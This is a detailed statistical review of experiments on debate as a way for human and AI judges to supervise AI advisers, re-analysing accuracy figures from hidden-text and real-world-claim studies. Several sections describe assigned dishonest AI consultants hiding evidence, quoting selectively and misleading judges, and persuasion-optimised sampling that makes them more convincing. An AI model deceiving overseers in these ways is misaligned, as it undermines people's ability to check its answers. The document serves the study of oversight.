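| Human debate minus GPT-4 debate | +6.3 points | −4 to 17 |
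| Human consultancy minus GPT-4 consultancy | −6.3 points | −19 to 6 |

The third row directly tests whether skill changes the gain from debate. Its interval includes zero, as do the separate intervals for debate and consultancy. A significant gain with human debaters and a non-significant one with GPT-4 do not establish that the two gains differ. Debate may still have helped with GPT-4, since the result is consistent with a gain of up to 10 points.

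Skilled human consultants and GPT-4 differed more clearly when they defended the wrong answer. Judges were right in 60% of these sessions with human consultants and 87% with GPT-4. If each kind of consultant was honest in exactly half of the sessions, the difference is about 26 points, with an interval from 9 to 44.

Human consultants also seem to have been better at getting a correct answer accepted. Judges were right in 74% of the sessions with an honest GPT-4 consultant and, by the same reconstruction, in about 88% of those with an honest human consultant. Across honest and dishonest consultants, judges sided with humans in roughly 64% of sessions and with GPT-4 in 43%. The humans' greater persuasiveness therefore raised judges' accuracy when the consultant was honest and lowered it when the consultant was dishonest, and the two effects partly cancelled out in the overall accuracy for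 consultancy.

GPT-4's low figure is probably explained by how judges learned to question it. In feedback sessions, they advised each other to ask the model to summarize the whole story or assess the other answer, because its replies often revealed when it was defending the wrong answer. This weakness may come from training to be helpful and honest, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, rather than from a general lack of skill at argument. If so, the students and GPT-4 differed in more than skill, and a later model without the weakness could do better as a dishonest consultant without being a better debater.

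The researchers also support the claim about skill with an error analysis. In 11 of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a more skilled debater would presumably have used. In 13 of the 25 consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and more skilled consultants would presumably hide it even better. If judges had got those 11 debates right, debate accuracy would have been 92%, close to the ceiling. But Michael and colleagues concede that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too, and they call for experiments on how results change as both sides improve. They also assigned the causes of the errors themselves, knowing which format each session had used.

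Other mistakes had more to do with the judges. In 9 of the 24 debates, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 6, the judge ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other, and in 2, the judge ended it immediately after switching to the other answer. A rule requiring one more round in such cases would be easy to test.

### How the even split shapes the result

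Almost all of debate's advantage over consultancy comes from the sessions with dishonest consultants. Assuming again that 48 of the 96 human consultants were honest, the gain from debate is 24 points over dishonest consultants (interval 9 to 39) and −3 points over honest ones (interval −14 to 8). The published gain is the average of these two figures because the design weights them equally.

If $h$ is the share of consultants who defend the correct answer, and judges respond to each kind as they did in the experiment, the gain in percentage points is

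$$84.4 - \bigl[\,87.5\,h + 60.4\,(1-h)\,\bigr]$$

It would be about 17 points if a quarter of the consultants were honest, just under 4 if three quarters were, and zero if 89% were. These figures are not predictions, because judges who knew the mix would probably adjust how much they trusted the consultants.

Human debate still scores higher than human consultancy on the measure that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed, which does not depend on the mix. The scores calculated from the reconstructed shares are 1.69 for human debate and ln(0.875/0.396) ≈ 0.79 for human consultancy. GPT-4 consultancy scores about 1.7, as high as human debate, because GPT-4 was much less convincing when it defended a wrong answer.

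Dishonest consultants succeeded only 40% of the time. Readers of the paper wondered why, since a consultant who said nothing would win half of the sessions if the judge had to guess. But the judge could see which answer the consultant had to defend, and could have chosen the other one because a consultant who refused to cooperate would have looked dishonest. The feedback sessions therefore taught consultants to seem cooperative and judges not to mistake cooperation for honesty. Judges also learned to raise the opposing interpretation with the consultant themselves, and to ask for passages by line number from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided.

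In a debate, the opponent does this work for the judge. The experiment had no condition in which judges heard both cases without any exchange between them, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the opponent's rebuttals and how much from hearing the other case. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) later tested such a condition with AI models. An AI judge was given the speeches of two consultants, one for each answer, neither of whom had seen the other's. This "double consultancy" closed most of the gap in accuracy between debate and ordinary consultancy. If human judges behave the same way, most of the 10 points would come from hearing both sides. However, the debaters and consultants in that study were versions of a small language model, and were probably worse at rebuttal than a university debate team.

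### What the robustness check controls for

The calculation of the 10.5-point gain treats all 250 sessions as independent, although 19 people judged them and some judged better than others. If the better judges happened to hear more debates than consultancies, debate would look better than it is. Michael and colleagues checked for this with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each condition while allowing for differences between judges. The log-odds of a correct judgment are the sum of four terms:

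$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{condition}} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{judge, condition}}$$

The first term is the baseline for human debates, and the second is the shift for another condition. The third accounts for each judge's overall skill, and the fourth for a judge being unusually good or bad in a particular condition. The baseline was 1.8, which corresponds to 86% accuracy for a typical judge. The shift for human consultancy was −0.7, which lowers accuracy to 75%. The estimated gain from debate over consultancy is therefore about 11 points, almost the same as in the raw data, so differences in judges' overall skill do not seem to explain it.

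The check does not make the estimate more precise. The p-value for the shift is 0.0487, which implies a standard error of about 0.36 and an interval for the odds ratio of roughly 1.0 to 4.0. The estimated shift for GPT-4 consultancy was 0.0, so a typical judge with a GPT-4 consultant was estimated to be about as accurate as one who heard a human debate. But judges varied greatly in how well they handled GPT-4 consultants. The model's estimates imply that a judge one standard deviation below average would be right about 53% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation above average about 97% of the time. These estimates are also rough, because there were only 76 such sessions.

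The statistical model does not account for when a session took place. Human debates began in February 2023, but the researchers developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July. By the summer, participants had judged many human debates but were still learning to judge consultancies, which would favour debate. They also knew the stories and each other's tricks better, which could favour consultancy, although consultants who had debated for months may also have become better at deceiving. The data cannot separate these effects. The participants also changed during the study, and the model accounts for changes among the judges but not among the debaters and consultants, whose skill matters at least as much.

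The model also doesn't account for differences in difficulty between questions. The 154 debates covered only about 106 questions, and the 96 consultancies about 61. If the debates included easier questions, the model's estimate of debate's benefit would be too high. Michael and colleagues checked whether outcomes tended to agree across sessions on the same question or story, as they would if some questions were much easier than others. Outcomes for the same question varied about as much as outcomes in general. This is reassuring, but the evidence is weak because most questions had only one session in a given condition.

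### The two judges who made no mistakes

Two judges decided a combined 36 of the human debates and chose the correct answer every time. One of the paper's authors said in an online discussion that the two judges were himself and Julian Michael, the first author. These 36 debates account for 23% of all the human debates and 28% of the correct judgments.

Without these 36 debates, the remaining judges were right in 94 of 118, or 80%. The gain over the full set of consultancies falls to 5.7 points, with an interval from −6 to 17. This comparison is unfair to debate because it removes the two best judges, chosen by their results, from the debate side only. A fair comparison would also leave out the consultancies they judged, but the paper does not report how many there were or how often the two were right. Suppose they judged the same share of the consultancies, or about 22. If they were right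 in all of those, leaving the two judges out of both sides would raise the gain to 13 points. If they were right about as often as everyone else, the gain would be about 5 points. Michael has written that they did comparatively worse in the other conditions, which makes the upper end of this range less likely.

The mixed-effects model partly deals with this problem by allowing for each judge's skill, both in general and in a particular condition, but it can't show whether other people would judge debates equally well. The two authors had helped to design the format, and they knew what the experiment was meant to test and which condition they were judging. This doesn't imply that they judged unfairly, and they could not know which debater was honest. But their perfect record may reflect their extensive experience and motivation more than the effect debate has on an ordinary judge's accuracy.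 One of them drew the more hopeful conclusion that careful judging could raise debate accuracy to at least 90%. The top half of the judges reached that level, although some would have done so by luck, since many of them judged only a handful of debates.

### How critics and the researchers read the result

habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, posted a link to the paper on a forum, where one commenter called it effectively a negative result. Four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons of accuracy, and the paper reported a significant difference for only one of them, at p = 0.04 without correcting for multiple tests. A standard correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. The commenter had never expected much from debate, but found the gain smaller than even a sceptic would have predicted, and suspected that academic incentives had led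 the authors to interpret the result positively.

Michael replied that no correction was necessary because human debate against human consultancy had been the primary comparison, where the team expected a clear difference. That is a good answer if the team chose the comparison before seeing any results. This is only partly possible, because the researchers had already been collecting debates for about four months when they developed consultancy. The suspicion about incentives is harder to defend, since some of the same researchers had already published the two null results on timed-access debate.

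He also gave reasons to expect a small gain even if debate works well. The judge's disadvantage was not having read a story that takes about half an hour to read, and he expects the benefit of debate to grow with the difference in knowledge. A patient judge can learn a lot by questioning a consultant about such a short text, which makes consultancy a fairly strong baseline here. Each human debate also took about two hours of people's time, so a much larger sample would have been hard to collect. These are reasonable explanations for a modest and imprecise result, but the experiment did not vary the knowledge gap, so it does not test the most important of them.

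In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers took the result as evidence that developers should use debate for hard tasks once models argue well enough for it to matter. The researcher cautioned that the result came from a single kind of task. Others have cited the finding without its margin of error. For example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise it as showing that debate outperforms consultancy when the text is hidden from the judge.

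The finding that GPT-4 debates gave no advantage became outdated sooner. Within a few months, Khan and colleagues reported that human judges reached 88% accuracy when AI debaters argued over hidden texts.

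## Hidden-text experiments with AI debaters

In the experiment that Khan and colleagues ran between November 2023 and January 2024, both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then a new OpenAI model. Human judges who could not see the story chose the correct answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Without help, they were right 60% of the time. Debate's gain over consultancy was about 10 points, close to what Michael and colleagues had found with human debaters, but based on 953 judgments instead of 250.

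### Selecting the arguments and the judges

For every turn, GPT-4-Turbo generated 16 versions of its argument. Another copy of the model, without access to the story, compared each version with a dummy reply in which the opponent only claimed to be right, and estimated how likely it would be to favor the argument. The version with the highest estimate went into the debate. The same process selected the consultants' arguments. This method, called best-of-16 sampling, does not use the correct answers, so developers could also apply it to questions whose answers nobody can check.

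Software checked whether each quotation matched the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation. Judges saw matching quotations in green and all others in yellow. Each debater's prompt included a private scratchpad for planning and instructions to state its case in the first round, criticise the opponent's argument in the second and answer criticism in the third.

Khan and colleagues hired 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a company that supplies annotators, and paid them $35 an hour. The judges practised for a week on easier questions, seeing the correct answers afterwards, and spent a second week answering 24 harder questions without feedback. The researchers dropped the quarter who agreed least with the other judges, along with anyone whose written explanations were poor, which left 21. They ignored accuracy in this selection because overseers of a very capable system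 would have no correct answers to select by. They later found that ranking the judges by accuracy would have given nearly the same order. The results therefore describe fairly accurate judges, who had also made 2,362 judgments in pilot experiments before the test began. Over the whole project the researchers collected 6,476 judgments.

All 21 judges answered the same 47 questions. The form of help each judge received on each question was assigned by rotation, and the software generated a new transcript every time. Debate therefore could not have gained an advantage from easier questions, as it could have in the 2023 study.

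### Accuracy with each form of help

Debate and consultancy each had a static version, in which the judge read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, in which the judge could ask questions or comment between rounds. Consultancy requires someone to question the consultant, so GPT-4-Turbo did this in the judge's place in the static version.

The paper charts the accuracy of the four versions but prints few of the counts, so most of the figures below are reconstructions.

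| Form of help | Judgments | Correct | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static debate | about 238 | about 210 | 88% | 84% to 92% |
| Interactive debate | about 238 | about 210 | 88% | 84% to 92% |
| Static consultancy | about 238 | about 182 | about 76% | 71% to 82% |
| Interactive consultancy | about 238 | about 194 | about 82% | 77% to 86% |
| All debates | 476 | 419 | 88% | 85% to 91% |
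| All consultancies | 477 | 373 | 78% | 74% to 82% |
| No help | 480 | 288 | 60% | 56% to 64% |

The totals for all debates and all consultancies are the most reliable of these figures. Judges were wrong 161 times, and Khan and colleagues list the causes as percentages of the errors in each format. Those percentages fit 57 errors in debates and 104 in consultancies, which add up to 161. The judgments were split about equally among the four versions, and accuracy was identical in the two kinds of debate. The accuracies for the two kinds of consultancy are rougher because they are calculated backwards from the published p-values, 0.001 for the static comparison and 0.048 for the interactive one. They imply 376 correct judgments in consultancies, three more than the error counts do.

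| Comparison | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All debates over all consultancies | 9.8 points | 5 to 15 |
| Static debate over static consultancy | about 12 points | 5 to 19 |
| Interactive debate over interactive consultancy | about 7 points | 0 to 13 |
| All debates over no help | 28 points | 23 to 33 |
| All consultancies over no help | 18 points | 12 to 24 |

The odds ratio for debate against consultancy is 2.0, with an interval from 1.4 to 2.9. The interval is somewhat too narrow because it was calculated as if the judgments were independent, although they concern only 47 questions. Even so, the overall result does not depend on one or two judgments, unlike the result with human debaters.

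### What the 28 points consist of

Judges were 18 percentage points more accurate with consultancy, in which a single adviser lied half of the time, than with no help. Debate added another 10 points. Most of the 28-point gain therefore comes from help that consultancy also provides, such as verified passages from the story. The researchers measured unaided accuracy after the main test had started, in a separate experiment with a different set of 24 questions. If those questions were harder or easier to guess than the ones in the main test, the 28-point figure would be too large or too small.

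Nobody showed the human judges the quotations alone, so it is unknown how much of their accuracy came from the arguments. Khan and colleagues did try this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was much more accurate with only the quotations than with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only the arguments. The researchers concluded that free text of any kind helps the side defending the wrong answer, but they kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read. Parrish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in human judges with timed access to the story. In a survey during the pilots, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations. It is quite possible that human judges in the hidden-text design would also do better without the arguments. Testing this would require only the existing transcripts, with everything but the quotations removed.

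The share of the gap that debate recovered depends on the accuracy one assumes for an expert who has read the story. With the QuALITY readers' figure of 89%, it is

$$\frac{88-60}{89-60} = \frac{28}{29} \approx 97\%$$

and with 92.5% it is

$$\frac{88-60}{92.5-60} = \frac{28}{32.5} \approx 86\%$$

The second ceiling is GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy when it could read the whole story, which happens to match Michael and colleagues' estimate for people. Neither figure is quite right for these questions. The 89% comes from the whole HARD subset, but Khan and colleagues used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. If careful readers would get all of these questions right, debate recovered 70% of the gap.

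| Assumed expert accuracy | Gap recovered by debate | Gap recovered by consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 97% | 62% |
| 92.5% | 86% | 55% |
| 100% | 70% | 45% |

Chance variation in the accuracy of debate affects the share of the gap recovered about as much as the choice of ceiling does. With the lower ceiling of 89%, debate would recover 86% of the gap if its accuracy were 85%, the bottom of its confidence interval, and 107% if it were 91%, the top. A value above 100% suggests that the ceiling is too low. The conclusion that debate closes almost the whole gap therefore depends as much on the 89% ceiling as on debate's accuracy.

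### Dishonest consultants caused most of the difference

Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every wrong judgment. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that refuted it. When a judge asked for contrary evidence and received none, the judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. In another 14%, the judge accepted the answer of a dishonest consultant who had offered no plausible evidence.

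Judges were right 78% of the time across all consultancies. If they were as accurate with honest consultants as they were in debates, they were right about 68% of the time with dishonest ones. If they were right 95% of the time with honest consultants, the figure for dishonest ones would be about 61%. On either assumption, judges were at least 20 points more accurate in debates than with dishonest consultants, but no more accurate than with honest ones. The pattern was much the same with human consultants in the 2023 study.

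In 38 of the 57 debates that were judged wrongly (67%), the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the question or repeating one from an earlier round. In 25%, the judge misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. If judges had got those 38 debates right, accuracy would have been 96%. But a better model would presumably also choose better quotations for the wrong answer, so 96% is an optimistic bound.

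Asking questions did not make judges of debates more accurate, which surprised the researchers because a judge can direct the debaters to whatever is still unclear. With about 238 judgments in each version, the difference was zero with a margin of about 6 points either way, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible. Questions may have been more useful in consultancy. Judges who questioned the consultant themselves were about 5 points more accurate than judges who read GPT-4-Turbo's questioning, though the interval runs from −2 to 12. If that difference is real, it explains why debate's lead was smaller in the interactive version, since the lead in the static version would be partly due to GPT-4-Turbo's poor cross-examination.

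### How much judges and questions varied

Judges' accuracy varied less in debates than in consultancies. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the sessions with dishonest consultants, which some judges handled far better than others. Part of that spread must be chance, because each judge saw only about 11 dishonest consultants. If every judge had a true accuracy of 68%, their observed scores would still have had a standard deviation of about 14 points. The same calculation gives about 7 points for the roughly 23 debates per judge. This weakens the evidence that debate makes a judge's individual skill matter less.

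Accuracy also varied less between questions in debate than in consultancy, though this difference was smaller. Each question had about ten debates and ten consultancies, too few to identify the hard questions reliably.

Several judges answered each question with the same form of help, so the researchers also combined their answers. Using six votes weighted by confidence raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Accuracy in consultancy also rose but remained lower than in debates. Each judge had read a different transcript, so the improvement may come from cancelling out either judges' mistakes or badly argued debates.

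Judges in debates were also somewhat underconfident, unlike the overconfident judges of 2023. In static debates, judges were at least 75% sure of 65% of their judgments, and 94% of those were correct. The rating scale stopped at 95%, which prevented the extremely confident mistakes that had greatly lowered the earlier judges' scores.

### AI judges gained twice as much over consultancy

The same paper reports results with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The model made each judgment twice, the second time with the answers in reverse order, because AI judges tended to favour an answer based on its position.

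| | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Gain of debate over consultancy | 10 points | 22 points |
| Gain of debate over no help | 28 points | 28 points |
| Odds ratio, debate against consultancy | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over no help for both human judges and the AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for people but only 6 for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo therefore gained 22 points from debate over consultancy, more than twice what people gained, which mainly reflects how easily a lone adviser misled it. Some of the difference also comes from measuring gains in points, since people started closer to the ceiling, and the odds ratios are less far apart.

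AI judges made it easier to test how the debaters' skill affects the results. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision, and rated each by how often it persuaded the judge. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent. In consultancy, accuracy fell because selection made dishonest consultants more convincing.

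There is less evidence that human judges respond in the same way. In another experiment, with 32 questions and 519 judgments, people judged debates between two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. The judges were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy in static debates ranged from 86% to 92%. But results for the two weaker debaters were almost the same, although their ratings were further apart than those of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Each experiment also used its own questions. Human judges may respond to a difference between poor and good debaters even if their accuracy does not rise steadily with an AI judge's rating of the debaters.

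All of these gains depend on the hidden text. Khan and colleagues had previously tried debates on ten public benchmarks, with an AI judge that had the same information as the debaters. On all but one, debate did worse than asking the model directly. It also failed to help when Claude 2 judged debates between stronger GPT-4 debaters. They then recommended QuALITY partly because a model arguing for a wrong answer can find plausible quotations there, whereas on mathematics or factual questions it often concedes. Their 10-point gain therefore comes from a setting chosen because debate works in it.

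### Why GPT-4 debaters helped here but not in 2023

In the earlier study, judges were 2 points less accurate with GPT-4 debates than with GPT-4 consultancies. Debate's gain over consultancy differs by 12 points between the two studies, with an interval from −1 to 25, so chance could account for much of the difference.

If there is a real difference, it lies mostly in the debates. Accuracy in consultancy was about the same in both studies (80% and 78%), but accuracy in debate was 78% in the first and 88% in the second, a difference of 10 points (interval 1 to 19). Selecting the most persuasive of 16 arguments is the obvious explanation, but debate also beat consultancy without selection in Khan and colleagues' first pilot, which used an ordinary version of GPT-4 and had 32 questions and 567 judgments.

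Better instructions are a more likely cause. GPT-4 had quoted little new evidence in 2023 and often repeated itself. The later prompts told debaters to always introduce new quotations, gave them different advice for each round and made them plan on the scratchpad. Adding the scratchpad raised GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness more than any other prompt change the researchers tested. The fixed length of three rounds probably mattered less. It stopped judges from ending a debate too soon, but judges in 2023 had let GPT-4 debates run for 3.8 rounds on average.

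Average accuracy with consultancy was similar in the two studies, but judges in 2023 exposed most dishonest GPT-4 consultants by questioning them and did worse with honest ones. Khan and colleagues' dishonest consultants were harder to catch because the team had put considerable effort into stopping consultants from conceding and, in the static version, judges could not ask questions. The interactive version is the fairer comparison with 2023, and its gain of about 7 points is easier to reconcile with the earlier result than the static version's 12 points. The two studies also had different judges, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

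### Replications

No one appears to have published a repeat of the human study with newer debaters, and the closest attempts use AI judges. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the original code on 40 questions for about $60, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no selection of arguments. The judge was right in 33 of 40 debates, 39 of 40 consultancies with an honest consultant, 13 of 40 with a dishonest one, and on 16 of 40 questions without help. Fleming reports a consultancy average of 57.5%, but these counts give 52 of 80, or 65%. Debate therefore beat consultancy by 17.5 points, with an interval from about 2 to 33. This supports the finding for AI judges and again suggests that it does not require best-of-16 sampling. It is not independent evidence about people, and it reuses the same model, dataset and software.

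*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also uses hidden-text debates over QuALITY questions, but with AI models as judges. The human study left open whether judges benefit from the exchange between debaters or just from hearing two advisers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a preliminary test of this on programming problems, in which an AI judge did no better with two independent consultants than with one, and a smaller judge did significantly worse. Arnesen and colleagues had found the opposite with stories, where adding a second consultant closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate. Two consultants who quote evidence from a hidden story give the judge information it lacks, but consultants who each defend their own program may do this less.

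Since then, human judges have heard newer AI debaters only in studies where the debaters had no hidden story to quote from. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on disputed factual claims, and Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments. The 88% figure comes from GPT-4-Turbo debaters and 21 practised judges, and no study has tested whether people would do better or worse with the far more capable debaters of 2026.

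## Debates about real-world facts, where judges already hold beliefs

Judges often already have opinions about subjects such as vaccines, masks and nuclear fusion, which they don't have about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. Their verdicts can therefore depend on those opinions as well as on the arguments they hear. Two studies tested debate on judges with prior beliefs. In both, accuracy was about 9 or 10 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but the second study was too small to distinguish that difference from chance.

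### COVID-19 claims: a gain of 10 points over consultancy

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers surveyed 650 Americans about the pandemic and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed 121 claims, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Experts had checked the claims against scientific articles.

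GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the debaters and the consultants. Each session had three rounds, and judges could ask questions. The models could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported false claims, while the judges could rely only on the arguments. Before and after each session, judges marked the claim true or false and rated their confidence.

The last two columns of the table are computed from the published percentages and session counts.

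| Judges | Debate sessions | Accuracy before and after debate | Consultancy sessions | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Gain of debate over consultancy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 448 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 448 | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.0 points | 4 to 16 |
| Mainstream | 232 | 64.2% → 71.1% | 227 | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points | 6 to 24 |
| Sceptical | 216 | 62.0% → 69.0% | 221 | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points | −4 to 14 |

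The overall odds ratio is 1.6, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.1. This interval treats the sessions as independent, although each judge completed about seven consultancies and nine debates. Clustering by judge would have to multiply the variance by 2.6 before the interval included 1, meaning no effect, which would require very large differences in ability between judges.

The paper reports p < 0.01 for the overall gain and for the mainstream group. For the sceptics, it gives p = 0.2 in the text but p < 0.01 in the caption of its main chart. The caption must be wrong, since the standard test for two proportions gives about 0.29 with these counts. The caption also gives p < 0.01 for the small fall in accuracy after consultancy. Judges in consultancies changed 79 answers from wrong to right and 85 from right to wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

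A second problem is that the debates had more practised and more carefully selected judges than the consultancies. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges' accuracy before the sessions was only 1.8 points higher, and subtracting each condition's starting accuracy reduces debate's advantage to 8.3 points, with an interval from 1 to 16. This adjusts for what the judges already knew, but not for how carefully they read arguments. A fairer comparison would use only the consultancies of the 51 judges who went on to debates.

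Debate also made the judges' confidence ratings more accurate, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives a claim and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and a judge who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 over the debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 over the consultancies.

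### Did the two belief groups really differ?

The abstract describes the improvement as most significant for judges with mainstream beliefs. As with the human and GPT-4 debaters of 2023, one significant gain and one non-significant gain do not establish a difference. Here the difference between the two gains is 15.2 − 4.7 = 10.4 points before rounding, and its variance is the sum of their variances:

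$$10.4 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.0444^2 + 0.0451^2}\times 100 \approx 10.4 \pm 12.4$$

The interval runs from −2 to 23 points, and p is about 0.10. In a similar test with a mixed-effects model, the researchers estimated that debate's odds ratio was 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges as for sceptics (interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13). Debate's effect may well differ between the groups, but this experiment does not establish that it does.

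Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges by 7.5 points and raised that of sceptics by 5, so any difference between the two groups is not due to debate. Readers can use the published breakdown to separate honest from dishonest consultants.

| Judges | Accuracy with an honest consultant | Accuracy with a dishonest consultant |
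|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% (93 of 108) | 29% (34 of 119) |
| Sceptical | 82% (90 of 110) | 47% (52 of 111) |
| All | 84% (183 of 218) | 37% (86 of 230) |

Mainstream judges' 15-point gain mostly reflects how badly they did with dishonest consultants. When a dishonest consultant challenged a correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it in 46 of 76 sessions, compared with 25 of 64 for sceptics. Mainstream judges may have been more willing to trust an assistant that cited sources, though the study did not test this.

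Dishonest consultants misled judges much more often here than in the hidden-text experiments, where judges still chose the correct answer about 60% of the time or more. Judges were more accurate with honest consultants than with debate. If 70% of the consultants were honest and judges responded to each kind as they did here, debate would have no advantage over consultancy. For the human consultants of 2023, the share would have to be 89%.

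The study is also a weaker test of prior beliefs than its design suggests. Before any help, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%, so a judge's general view of the pandemic barely predicted whether they could judge a particular claim about antibodies or droplets.

### A smaller gain on climate claims

In the first version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, only AI judges assessed claims about climate change. The conference version adds human judges for these claims, and its abstract reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate change. Since the COVID-19 gain was 10 points, the climate gain was about 4.

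The 4-point gain on climate claims is less than half the gain on COVID-19 claims, but the two results may still be compatible. If the climate study had 448 sessions per condition and accuracy near 65%, the confidence interval around its gain would run from about −2 to 10 points. Excluding zero would take roughly 1,100 sessions per condition. The result is therefore weak evidence both that debate helps with climate claims and that it helps less with them than with COVID-19 claims.

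### Before-and-after gains are a different quantity

The abstract also describes debate as moving sceptical judges towards accurate views, with a gain of 4.7 points. But 4.7 points is how far their accuracy after debate exceeded their accuracy after consultancy. Their own accuracy rose by 7 points. For mainstream judges the two measures differ even more:

$$\underbrace{71.1-55.9}_{15.2} = \underbrace{(71.1-64.2)}_{6.9} + \underbrace{(63.4-55.9)}_{7.5} + \underbrace{(64.2-63.4)}_{0.8}$$

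The first term on the right is the before-and-after gain in accuracy from debate, the second is the loss from consultancy, and the third is the small difference in starting accuracy. Less than half of the 15.2 points comes from these judges' beliefs becoming more accurate.

A before-and-after gain uses each judge's first answer as an unaided baseline, so a group that happens to know more does not distort the result. However, the gain includes the effect of everything that happens between the two answers. Judges might improve because they think about the question for longer, or because any text on the subject would have taught them something. Some might change their answer because they suspect the researchers expect it.

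Chance switching can also look like improvement. Suppose 40 of 100 judges start with the correct answer, and a quarter of the judges switch at random. On average, 15 of the 60 wrong answers become right and 10 of the 40 right ones become wrong, so accuracy rises by 5 points although nobody has learned anything. A comparison group that answers twice with a different kind of help, or none, can reveal such effects if its members resemble those who heard the debates.

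### Scientific discoveries: a gain of 16 points over the judges' first answers

Carro and colleagues used both kinds of comparison in a study published in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs, exascale computers and the synthesis of mirror molecules, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each. Participants first said which of two general statements about a development they believed. The researchers called those who chose the correct statement "grounded" judges and the rest "erroneous" judges. All participants then chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Each participant took part in only one session, so nobody could carry over knowledge from an earlier one.

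Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, wrote all the arguments, in three rounds of at most 100 words per side. The debaters had to stay consistent with a general belief, even if it was implausible. In one debate, the correct statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The debater defending it pointed out that Concorde had entered service in 1976. The opponent, who had to maintain that no one had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, argued that a country cannot ban something that does not exist.

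Some participants read a debate and then discussed the question, either with other people or with two AI models. They answered again after reading the debate but before the discussion, which gives two more measurements of debate alone. The table converts the published percentages into counts, and its intervals are reconstructions. The percentages in each row match whole numbers of judges, including 92 for the main debate condition and 89 for the one with a related question.

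| Condition | Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | +16.3 points | 7 to 26 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 66 (52.0%) | 80 (63.0%) | +11.0 points | 3 to 19 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 53 (50.5%) | 57 (54.3%) | +3.8 points | −7 to 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | −2.5 points | −17 to 12 |
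| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 45 (50.6%) | 52 (58.4%) | +7.9 points | −4 to 20 |

The main result is in the first row, where judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the judges who changed their answer. Of these, 19 switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. If debate had no effect, switches in either direction should be about equally common, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.003. Correcting for the number of tests in the study raised that to .028.

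These judges started with unusually low accuracy, below chance, so even 23 random switches would have raised it by about 4 points. The actual gain was 16 points, because judges corrected 35% of their wrong answers and gave up only 11% of their right ones. But 16 points is the largest of three estimates of the same effect. A better estimate is probably the 10-point gain (interval 5 to 16) across all 324 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%.

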